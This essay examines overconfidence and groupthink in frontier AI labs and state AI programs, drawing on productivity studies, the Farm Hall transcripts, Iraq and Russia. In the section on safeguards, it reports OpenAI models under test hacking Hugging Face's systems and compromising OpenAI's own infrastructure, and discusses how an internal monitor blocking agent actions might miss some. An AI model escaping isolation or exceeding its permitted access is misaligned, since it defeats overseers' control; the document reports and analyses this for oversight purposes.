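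These forecasts are too few to measure any lab's calibration, and journalists are more likely to remember bold predictions than cautious ones. Other forecasts are too vague to score. In April 2025, for example, Zuckerberg predicted that AI would "probably" do "maybe half the development" on one project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). The scorable forecasts suggest that lab leaders tend to expect advances several months too early. Outsiders have often erred in the other direction, like the academics who told Field and colleagues that they expected major obstacles to automated research. Any correction for insiders' optimism should therefore be modest, since someone who assumed that lab forecasts were mostly hype would have been badly wrong about programming.

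### Judging one's own speed

Staff at a lab see AI speeding up their own work, which gives them a reason to expect faster progress. But people can misjudge the speed-up even right after doing the work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that tests AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers chose 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or barred the use of AI.

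| Estimate of how AI changed the time a task took | Change |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but programmers thought it had taken 48. They worked on their own tasks and did not have to agree on an answer, so the mistake did not require groupthink. In a group, however, each person's impression of working faster would seem to confirm everyone else's. Outside experts, including some machine-learning experts at frontier labs, were even further off, so their advice would have made the programmers' forecast worse.

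The measured slowdown is out of date. From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a second trial with 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part before finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers 4% faster, although both results were compatible with no effect. The true gain was probably larger, since some programmers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR considers the results very weak evidence for the size of the gain, and they do not show whether programmers have become better at judging their own speed.

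In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. They typically thought that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have thought worth doing, such as building an interactive display for a minor dataset. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, or they may have put too much weight on it. METR looked closely at the seven people who reported the most extreme gains. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so its sample may not represent technical workers in general.

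Anthropic also relies on self-reports. In March 2026, it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was that its newest model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The programmers in the first trial thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks took 1.19 times as long. If Anthropic's staff misjudged their speed in the same proportion, they were really producing about 2.7 times as much (4 × 0.80 / 1.19). Nobody knows whether that proportion applies to them, but even an error this large would leave a substantial gain.

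Anthropic cited METR's research and said the true gain was probably somewhat lower than the poll result. It also reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. A group that ignores unwelcome evidence would be unlikely to publish these doubts, although readers may still remember the larger figures rather than the caveats.

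In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records made in July. Claude investigated how people had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or, one level below, collaborated under close direction on at least 90% of the work, but it did none of it entirely on its own.

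A separate copy of a model is not an independent judge, because both copies are likely to share the same blind spots. Suppose the judge wrongly promotes 15% of the collaborative tasks to the higher level and makes no mistakes in the other direction. If exactly 90% of tasks are at the two levels together and t is the true percentage that Claude leads, then:

t + 0.15 × (90 − t) = 26

This gives a true share of about 15%, not 26%. But the same bias would not easily explain the increase since February, provided Anthropic used the same method for both months. With that bias, the February result could be below 1% only if no more than about 7% of the work was at the collaborative level, which seems far too low for a company whose staff already used Claude for most of their programming. The increase is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

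Claude's ratings don't always favour Claude, either. In another study, Anthropic took 129 points in real research sessions where a person had chosen a poor next step, and asked Claude models what they would have done. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test at 127 points where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These results rule out a judge that always prefers Claude's suggestions, but not one with a smaller bias towards them. Outsiders could check the index more directly by rating a random sample of the same tasks.

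### The chance of leading

A lab can overestimate the technology without overrating its own position. Meta's executives expected too much from agents while worrying that their company would adapt too slowly. Similarly, Moore and Healy found that students who took hard quizzes overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others.

Outsiders can test whether a group of labs overrates its chances against rivals without knowing who will win, because the labs' true chances of finishing first cannot add up to more than 100%. If three labs put their own chances at 50%, 40% and 35%, the total is 125%, so together they are too optimistic by at least 25 percentage points, and by more if a fourth company might win. The test does not show which lab is wrong. Even if the total is below 100%, one lab could be overrating its chances while another underrates its own.

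Labs' odds of leading can be added together only if all the labs are forecasting the same thing. If one expects to lead in programming and another in science, both could be right. They would need to use the same measure, date and rule for ties. None of the forecasts above meets these conditions or gives odds of beating a rival. Until several labs state such odds, the claim that they overrate their chances of leading is untested. The way people choose employers gives a reason to predict that the odds would total more than 100%.

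The figures in Stanford HAI (2026), an annual report from a Stanford University institute, suggest how large a claim to a lead would have to be before it looked suspicious. The report ranks models by how often people prefer their answers in direct comparisons, using the Elo scale from chess. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On the usual Elo formula, the 22-point gap between first and fourth place means that people would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time:

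1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53

Even the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 1,424 points, would win about 39% of comparisons with Anthropic's model. With the leading companies so close, a lab that was 80% sure of leading a year later would need good private evidence. It might have some, since the ranking doesn't cover unreleased models or each company's supply of computing power.

A survey could help separate private knowledge from overplacement. If employees at every lab estimated each lab's chance of leading, an investigator could compare their estimates for their own lab with everyone else's. Suppose one lab's staff gave it a 45% chance and people elsewhere gave it 25%. That gap might reflect inside information or overplacement. If nearly every lab rated itself about 20 points higher than others did, overplacement would be the better explanation, because inside information should sometimes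 lower employees' estimates.

### Whether the safeguards hold

Lab leaders do not publicly claim to have solved safety. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely, and could not assume that safety work would keep pace with the models' abilities. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers that same weekend and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. But a lab that is modest about the distant future can still be overconfident about its everyday precautions.

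Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), most of Anthropic's tests of the model's ability to work alone had become too easy to reveal its limits. That left a staff survey as an important piece of evidence, but METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much about the overall risk. One respondent had not directly answered whether the model could soon do that job, and Anthropic had counted this as a no.

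METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because further tests and the lack of public reports of such automation since the model's release suggested that the model could not do the work. Anthropic was therefore right about the risk but more confident than its evidence justified, an error called overprecision. The miscounted answer favoured the conclusion that would let the company keep using its model. But one counting error is not enough to show a motive, and Anthropic had given METR non-public material that helped it criticize the report.

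Anthropic's monitoring figures show how difficult it is for outsiders to judge how well a safeguard works. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a monitor checks every action by the company's internal agents before it happens. In August 2026, it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Assuming all those blocks were justified, the monitor missed about 215 actions that month if it catches 99% of those it should block, and nearly 2,400 if it catches 90%. The number of blocks is the same either way, so it cannot show whether staff are right to trust the monitor. To find out, Anthropic would need to plant known dangerous actions and count how many got through.

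In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that models under test had hacked the outside systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). OpenAI's agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran the isolated computing environments it used for training. It had assumed that an agent inside such an environment could affect only what its designers intended. Before resuming some of the work, OpenAI added restrictions, attacked its own environments to look for weaknesses and monitored more activity. This suggests that the isolation and the monitoring were both less complete than the company had believed.

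To measure how overconfident OpenAI was, an investigator would need to know how likely its staff had thought an escape was. If they had thought one somewhat likely and accepted the risk, their forecast could have been sound even if their decision was reckless. The company's response makes it less likely that they had knowingly accepted the risk. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and began to require stronger evidence that models behave as intended throughout training.

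A group process could have caused the mistake. Engineers may have doubted the isolation and kept quiet, or a manager may have failed to pass on a warning. OpenAI's account does not describe an earlier warning, but a company has little reason to disclose one. Investigators would need the security reviews and messages from before July to find out.

Without such records, ordinary error is a sufficient explanation. Suppose an isolated environment has a flaw that an older model would find and exploit in one of every 100,000 runs. The chance of no escape in 10,000 runs is about 90%, and engineers could reasonably conclude that the environment was secure. If a more capable model finds the same flaw in one of every 1,000 runs, at least one escape in the next 10,000 is almost certain. The engineers' mistake would be to treat experience with a weaker model as evidence about a stronger one, much as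 NASA's managers drew too much comfort from earlier flights, and they could make it without anyone suppressing a doubt. A rushed schedule would make them less likely to retest the environment before each new model.

OpenAI reacted faster to its next warning. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that its unreleased model Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattack, and the company restricted it to more secure environments. Over the following week, the analysed training runs used 59.2% less computing power for Astra-class models, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI accepted that one model had a safety problem but gave up very little training overall, so the episode is only a weak test of whether it would believe a warning that required it to stop.

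## Are state AI programs and the bureaucracies behind them more exposed?

State AI programs look more exposed to overconfidence than companies do. If a frontier lab overrates its next model, customers will tell it so soon after the release, but a secret government program may have no customers, and the few outsiders allowed to examine it may depend on it for their careers. History supports part of that suspicion, but outsiders can mostly only make inferences about the current American and Chinese programs from how governments have organized them.

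### How secrecy can hide an error

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. Suppose a research plan contains a flaw that each expert has a 5% chance of noticing. If 100 experts read the plan, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If secrecy limits the readers to ten, the chance is about 40%.

Governments also divide secret work into compartments, so that a spy who gets into one learns little about the others. But some mistakes are visible only to someone who can see into two compartments. For example, the staff planning a training run may expect 100,000 chips by June while the staff buying the chips know that only 60,000 will arrive. Even if both groups are competent and honest, the plan will be wrong until someone compares their figures.

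Officials' careers may depend on a program, much as lab employees' finances depend on the value of their shares. A state program also lacks a market test, since a ministry can keep paying for a system that nobody would buy. But a secret program doesn't have to impress investors every year, and its staff can discuss problems without revealing them to a competitor.

The main counter-argument is that a government is made up of rival organizations. Armies, intelligence services and finance ministries compete for money, and each can gain by exposing another's mistakes. Before the invasion of Iraq, for example, specialists in two American departments formally objected to parts of the weapons estimate, but its main conclusion stayed the same. Rival agencies are a good check if they have separate evidence, can see one another's plans, and answer to someone who wants to know which of them is right.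 If they rely on the same source or compete to please the same leader, more agencies may only produce more reports in favour of the plan.

### The news from Hiroshima

The closest historical parallel to a state AI race is the German uranium project of the Second World War. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Germany in December 1938, and by August 1939 Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, had started a research program. In July 1945, after Germany's surrender, the British confined ten German scientists, nine of whom had worked on the project, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. British intelligence recorded their conversations through hidden microphones for six months. When one of the scientists, Kurt Diebner, wondered whether there were microphones, the physicist Werner Heisenberg laughed and called the British old-fashioned, as Jeremy Bernstein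 recounts in The New York Review of Books.

On 6 August, the British officer in charge told Hahn that an atomic bomb had fallen on Japan, and Hahn told the others at dinner. *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, published by the online German history archive GHDI, records their disbelief. Heisenberg did not believe a word of it and suggested that some American "dilettante" had fooled his own side. His younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker doubted that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. Hahn, who had taken little part in the military work, told the others that they were all "second-raters" if the Americans had a uranium bomb. The official announcement at nine o'clock convinced them.

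*Bomb Apologetics*, by Bernstein and Cassidy, reports that the German scientists had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. The physicist Enrico Fermi had started a working reactor in Chicago in December 1942. When American troops reached the German reactor at Haigerloch in April 1945, it had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the Germans were at least 28 months behind. Even if they had thought they were only level with the Allies, they would have overrated their position relative to the Allies by that much.

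The news from Hiroshima corrected only part of the error. The next day, Weizsäcker read in a newspaper that the Allies could not yet control atomic energy. He concluded that they had no reactor and would still find the German work considerably valuable.

The German scientists had several clues that they were behind, which Wellerstein describes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Hahn remarked at Farm Hall that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov had noticed the same absence in 1942 and correctly inferred that the Americans had a secret nuclear program. An informant in Switzerland had told Heisenberg about a new American plant for heavy water, which the Germans wanted for their own reactor. In 1944, a German official asked Heisenberg about a rumour that the Americans had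 threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg first said he had told the official that such a bomb was not possible, but the next day he said he had called it absolutely possible.

Most of these clues were weak, and they are much easier to put together in hindsight. But the Germans did little to find better ones. Wellerstein found one serious inquiry, from early 1945, when German intelligence sent technical questions to a supposed agent in the United States whom the FBI controlled. The questions were about heavy water and uranium rods, but not about enriching uranium. Whoever wrote them seems to have assumed that the Americans were taking the same route as the Germans. By then the Americans had built huge reactors that used graphite instead of heavy water.

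### Pessimistic about the bomb, confident about the race

According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016), Heisenberg had decided by 1941 that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years. He thought it was beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' means too. That pessimism about the technology made it easy to be confident about the race, because if nobody could build a bomb before the war ended, there was no need to find out whether the Allies were building one.

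Heisenberg had never calculated how much uranium a bomb would need. He told Hahn on the night of 6 August that this was because he had never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain an explosion. Hahn pointed out that Heisenberg had once told him 50 kilograms and was now saying two tons.

Heisenberg then tried to calculate it. He reasoned that if each fission releases two neutrons and each of these splits another nucleus, the number of fissions doubles at every step. After 80 steps it reaches 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, which is roughly the number of nuclei a large explosion must split. He assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between fissions, in a random direction each time, so its typical distance from the start after 80 steps would be:

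6 × √80 ≈ 54 centimetres

He took this as the radius of the bomb and estimated its weight at about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that a uranium sphere of that size would weigh about 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. His more serious mistake was assuming that the sphere must contain the whole 80-step path. Many neutrons can escape as long as, on average, more than one neutron from each fission causes another fission. The radius can therefore be closer to the distance a neutron travels in a single step, which reduces the mass to tens of kilograms. On 14 August, after a week's thought, Heisenberg gave his colleagues a much better calculation. He had left the earlier estimate unchecked through almost six years of war.

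The decision not to build a bomb may still have been sensible. Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, reports that by the end of 1941 the German project had kept pace almost exactly with the work in the United States and Britain. A 150-page report then urged Army Ordnance to expand the project to an industrial scale. Army Ordnance refused because the war was going badly and materials were scarce, and it never reconsidered. Paul Harteck, one of the most effective scientists on the project, said at Farm Hall that the Americans had used a hundred times as many people. Germany probably could not have matched that effort, but its scientists wrongly assumed that no other country could manage it either.

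### Was it groupthink?

The uranium project had the insulation that Janis described, but it was not close-knit. Army Ordnance had divided the work among several institutes, which communicated poorly. According to the Nuclear Museum, Heisenberg surprised people at a 1942 meeting with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, by using the word "bomb". Many of the scientists and officials there had not known that one was possible.

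At Farm Hall, the youngest physicists complained that there had been no real cooperation. Horst Korsching said that each group had called the others unimportant, and Walther Gerlach, who had administered the project, shouted at him to stop contradicting. After Gerlach left, Karl Wirtz accused Gerlach and Diebner of having worked against the others the whole time. Competition between the groups had not produced a useful check. Bernstein writes that a rival group in Berlin had a better reactor design, with cubes of uranium instead of flat plates, but Heisenberg's prestige kept his own design dominant and he took most of the uranium. All the groups seem to have believed that Germany was ahead, and none had good evidence about the Americans.

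The recordings contain clearer signs of a group protecting itself after the failure. Max von Laue, the one scientist at Farm Hall who had not worked on the project, later described how the others developed a *Lesart*, or version of events, at the dinner table, in which they had not really wanted a bomb, either because they could not have finished it during the war or because they did not want one at all. Laue remembered that Weizsäcker led these discussions and Heisenberg was mostly silent. Erich Bagge, another of the scientists, told Diebner in private that Weizsäcker's claim was "absurd". Gerlach told Hahn that they must not say in front of the British that they should have tried harder.

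### What the transcripts cannot settle

Historians have argued about the scientists' motives since before Britain released the transcripts in 1992. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the American search for the German project, concluded in 1947 that the Germans had failed because they misunderstood the physics. In 1956, the journalist Robert Jungk described a conspiracy to keep the bomb from Hitler. He later admitted that his book was an example of wishful thinking, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022). After the release, Thomas Powers used the transcripts to present Heisenberg as a resister, while Paul Lawrence Rose used them to condemn him.

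One reason is that the record is incomplete. The British reused the discs after transcribing the parts they considered important, and almost all that survives is an English translation. Wellerstein also mentions signs that the scientists may have known about the microphones. They were prisoners in shock and contradicted themselves and one another, so a historian can find a quotation to support nearly any theory.

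Walker rejects both early accounts. He argues that the Germans understood the basic physics better than Goudsmit claimed, and that they had no reason to sabotage a bomb they did not expect anyone to build during the war. Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg after the war, agrees that neither sabotage nor moral scruples stopped the project, but thinks Heisenberg was relieved to have been spared the choice. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes the physicist Hans Bethe, who thought Heisenberg could have worked out the critical mass if he had tried, and took his ignorance of it as proof that he was not working on a bomb.

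The historians also disagree about whether one bad measurement held the project back. Bernstein writes that Walther Bothe wrongly ruled out graphite for the reactor in 1940 because his samples were impure, and that this probably delayed the Germans by years. Walker found that another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had discovered the error and reported it to Army Ordnance, which still preferred heavy water because very pure graphite was too expensive. If Walker is right, this secret project's internal review worked better than its reputation suggests.

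Whether the German scientists overrated their progress relative to the Allies (overplacement) is easier to judge than their motives. They dismissed the news at dinner on the first evening, before they had agreed on a version of events. Men who had knowingly held back a workable bomb would have had less reason to think the Americans were bluffing. Their disbelief alone doesn't show that they thought they were ahead, since they may have thought nobody could build a bomb so soon. Evidence that they did think so comes partly from what they expected their research to be worth after the war. Time also reported that Goudsmit told a Senate hearing the Germans had thought the Allies were even further from success than the Germans themselves were.

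### The Americans overestimated Germany

Secrecy led the Americans into the opposite error. According to OSTI's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, firmly believed for most of the war that they were racing Germany. They had some reason to believe this, because Germans had discovered fission, Heisenberg was one of the world's best physicists, and Allied intelligence knew that Germany was collecting heavy water.

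The Manhattan Project was also highly secret and compartmentalized, yet it succeeded. One difference is that General Leslie Groves, who ran it, sent people to find out what Germany was doing. In the autumn of 1943, he created the Alsos Mission, which followed the Allied armies through Europe to look for German scientists and documents. He chose Goudsmit for the mission partly because Goudsmit knew many German physicists and spoke their languages. By November 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum, Goudsmit had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. The United States kept building its bomb after the original reason for the race had gone, so correctly assessing a rival does not necessarily stop a program.

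### Reporting to a feared leader

The German scientists overrated themselves mostly without being afraid to tell Hitler the truth. Fear seems to have had a much larger effect in Iraq under Saddam Hussein. Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War, and some of its physicists later admitted exaggerating their progress. Associated Press' *Ex-bombmakers say they lied to Saddam* quotes one of them, Imad Khadduri, who wrote that the head of the program used "blatant exaggeration" when telling Saddam how much bomb material it was producing. The physicists said this after the American invasion of 2003, when they had good reason to make their old work look harmless, but it is very plausible that a program chief would inflate his results to please a dictator.

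Small exaggerations add up. Suppose a workshop produces 100 grams of material, and each of the five officials who pass on the figure raises it by 10%. The leader will read:

100 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 161 grams

He could work out the true amount if he knew that everyone added exactly 10%. But if each official might have added between 0% and 20%, the true amount could be anywhere from about 65 to 161 grams.

After the invasion, American researchers had a rare chance to study such a government from the inside. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006) drew on interviews with dozens of captured Iraqi leaders and hundreds of thousands of documents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Jerusalem Post quotes the project's finding that by the mid-1990s, most people near Saddam's inner circle knew that "everyone was lying to everyone else". An air defence officer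 said the lies started with the first lieutenants and continued up to Saddam.

Saddam did not believe that the Americans would fight their way to Baghdad. They had left Vietnam after losing 58,000 soldiers, whereas Iraq had lost 51,000 in a single battle against Iran. He thought they had stopped short in 1991 because they feared casualties. A few senior officers expected a ground invasion, but thought a long bombing campaign would come first, as it had in 1991. The start of ground and air attacks together surprised the whole leadership.

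Saddam had also deliberately weakened his army. He considered a coup the greatest danger, so he appointed relatives and loyal tribesmen as commanders, restricted training and limited social contact between senior officers. These precautions were reasonable given Iraq's long history of coups, including several attempts in the 1990s. But they also made the army less able to fight and left few people who could tell him so. Captured officers had an obvious interest in blaming Saddam for the defeat, but the documents support much of what they said.

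Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 looks similar, but historians have no comparable access to the Kremlin's files. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found later that year that Russian planners had expected to overrun Ukraine in about ten days. Only a small circle knew of the plan, and many officers learned they were going to war only days or hours in advance. Three days before the invasion, President Vladimir Putin humiliated the head of his foreign intelligence service on national television for giving an unclear answer, which was likely to discourage others from raising doubts.

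Some Russians did warn against the war in public. Earlier that month, the retired colonel Mikhail Khodaryonok wrote in a Russian military newspaper that Ukrainians would resist and that a quick victory was unlikely. But American intelligence agencies, whose analysts had no reason to fear Putin, also expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Fear may explain why Russian leaders did not hear or believe the doubts, but it cannot fully explain an error that American analysts also made.

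### Elected leaders also overrate their chances

Dominic Johnson, a political scientist, argued in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that leaders, like people generally, tend to overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects. He compared the crises that led to the First World War and the Vietnam War with the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis, which did not lead immediately to war, and found more evidence of inflated expectations in the crises that ended in war. He also discussed the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Johnson thought such illusions do more damage when leaders can avoid open debate. Elected leaders can also avoid debate, especially when a plan is secret.

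Johnson's four main cases have the same weakness as Janis's, because he knew how each had turned out. In a 2006 experiment that avoided this problem, Johnson and colleagues had about 200 people play a war game and predict how well they would do. Players generally overrated themselves, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. But the experiment tested individuals, not governments.

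Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that since the early 19th century, democracies had won more than 90% of the wars they started, compared with about 60% for dictatorships. One explanation is that elected leaders get better information and fear that voters will punish them for losing. But Alexander Downes showed in 2009 that the advantage became much less certain once he counted draws and reclassified countries that had joined wars already under way. Democracies have also usually been richer and had stronger allies, which may explain some of their victories. The evidence therefore suggests that open political systems help leaders judge whether they can win a war, but it doesn't show that they reliably prevent overconfidence.

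### The American race

Private companies, not a single state program, build the most capable AI models in the United States, while the government buys them, promotes them and restricts exports of advanced chips. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). AGI means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of mental work. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan and called victory imperative.

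Neither phrase shows that American officials overrate their chances, because fear of losing a race can motivate a call to win it as strongly as confidence can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who owns it, and that a rival is racing or will race. They question whether AGI would bring such dominance, and they did not think in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. The original Manhattan Project is an awkward model here because its leaders were wrong about their rival.

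Overplacement could also make a race more attractive than it should be. Suppose that two countries each value winning at 10 points, losing at −10, and the extra danger that racing creates at −3. An agreement not to race, which both could verify, is worth 0. If each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth:

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 − 3 = −3

Both should prefer the agreement. But if each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, racing seems worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − 3 = 1, and both will refuse an agreement that would benefit them. Their estimates add to 140%, so at least one must be too high.

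President Donald Trump announced the newest American body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Trump told the force to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of Americans. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the force's public outreach.

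Unwelcome advice might get lost because of the Super Intelligence Force's position in government. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Clayton leads the force, which is responsible for keeping America ahead of China, and also oversees the intelligence agencies that would judge how close China is. An analyst who found that China was not racing, or that America had already fallen behind, would be giving bad news to someone with a stake in the answer. Clayton has already said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

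The force will consult AI companies, public interest groups, religious organizations and the operators of critical infrastructure. The companies understand the technology, but many profit from a race. Most of the other groups can criticize the government freely but cannot see its secret intelligence. No announced member has both inside knowledge and independence from the president. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator, not an AI researcher. This makes him more dependent on advisers but perhaps less attached to any technical forecast.

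The government's vocabulary could also discourage disagreement. On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications where the law allows. In the same order, he told officials to draft a definition of the term. Officials who doubt that the term fits today's systems will have to use it before the government has defined it.

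All of this exposure is inferred from structure. The force is too new to have made a forecast that can be checked, and the announcement did not explain what powers or oversight it would have. Its members have varied backgrounds in law, business and finance. Congress, the courts and the press can still contradict it, and Clayton has said that the force will consider what Congress might do. The assumption that America currently leads also has some support, since American companies held the top four places in the March 2026 model ranking by Stanford's institute.

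### China's targets and its doubters

China has set more explicit targets. A 2017 national plan called for the country to keep pace with the most advanced nations in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Local officials compete to contribute to such plans, and their promotion can depend on reported success, so they have little reason to tell Beijing if an AI industry they announced barely exists.

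The economist Luis Martínez measured this kind of incentive in 2022 by comparing countries' reported growth with satellite measurements of growth in their night-time lights. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so a government whose economy grew by 4% would report 5.4%. This figure is an average across many countries, and it concerns published statistics, which a government may inflate to impress outsiders while its leaders use more accurate ones in private.

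Local officials in China misjudged a company in a related industry, chipmaking. Encouraged by national targets, officials in Wuhan backed Hongxin, which planned to spend about 128 billion yuan on an advanced chip factory but lacked the necessary expertise. It ran out of money and closed in 2021 without having produced chips for sale. That failure is a reason to be suspicious of reported progress in AI, but it is not evidence that China's leaders overrate their AI labs.

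Leading Chinese researchers have been modest in public about how they compare with American labs. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years. Tang Jie, a founder of the AI company Zhipu, warned that the gap might be widening. Both companies compete for customers and publish models that outsiders can test, so their staff have much better information about where they stand than the German physicists had.

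China's defence experts have expressed doubts too. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war for a 2024 study at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The experts who wrote them described serious problems with the Chinese military's data, computing, networks and sensors, and many worried about falling behind the United States. These articles are inconsistent with a system in which nobody dares to report a weakness.

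People may have other motives for being modest in public. A researcher who says that China is behind because it lacks chips is also asking for more chips, and a military author who describes a gap may want a larger budget to close it. They can also express such doubts fairly safely, because they are questioning only how hard the national goal will be to reach. Questioning whether China should try to lead in AI would be a riskier test of how much dissent the system allows. Published articles also don't show what officials tell Xi Jinping, the country's leader, so outsiders can establish that pessimistic assessments exist in China, but not whether they reach the people who set the targets.

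## Which safeguards against groupthink work, and which do AI programs have?

A doubt can improve a decision only if someone considers it before the decision is made. Experimenters have tried several ways to make groups do this, and the most successful depend on finding someone who really disagrees. A lab or ministry could use some of these methods at its next meeting. Other safeguards need outsiders who can see secret evidence, and by late 2026 two leading labs had begun to give a few outsiders access.

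### Assigned critics and genuine ones

A devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against its favoured plan. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to test candidates for sainthood, and Kennedy gave a similar job to two advisers during the missile crisis. In a related technique called dialectical inquiry, the critic also proposes a different plan.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had also both helped groups do better than when they worked from unchallenged expert advice. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy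 and Consensus Approaches*, found that managers made better strategic decisions with a devil's advocate than by seeking consensus, but accepted those decisions less readily.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic is as useful as a sincere one. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive, and all of them favoured a low sum. They saw prewritten messages that appeared to come from the rest of their group. In some groups, one apparent member argued for a high sum, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but participants who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides more evenly, while those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons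 for their own view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested three kinds of devil's advocate on a management problem. Participants did not know the first one's real opinion, but they knew that the second disagreed with the position she was assigned to argue and that the third agreed with it. Participants who had faced a sincere dissenter, whom no one had asked to disagree, went on to propose more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the three, even the third, who typed the same words as the dissenter. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they cannot change her mind.

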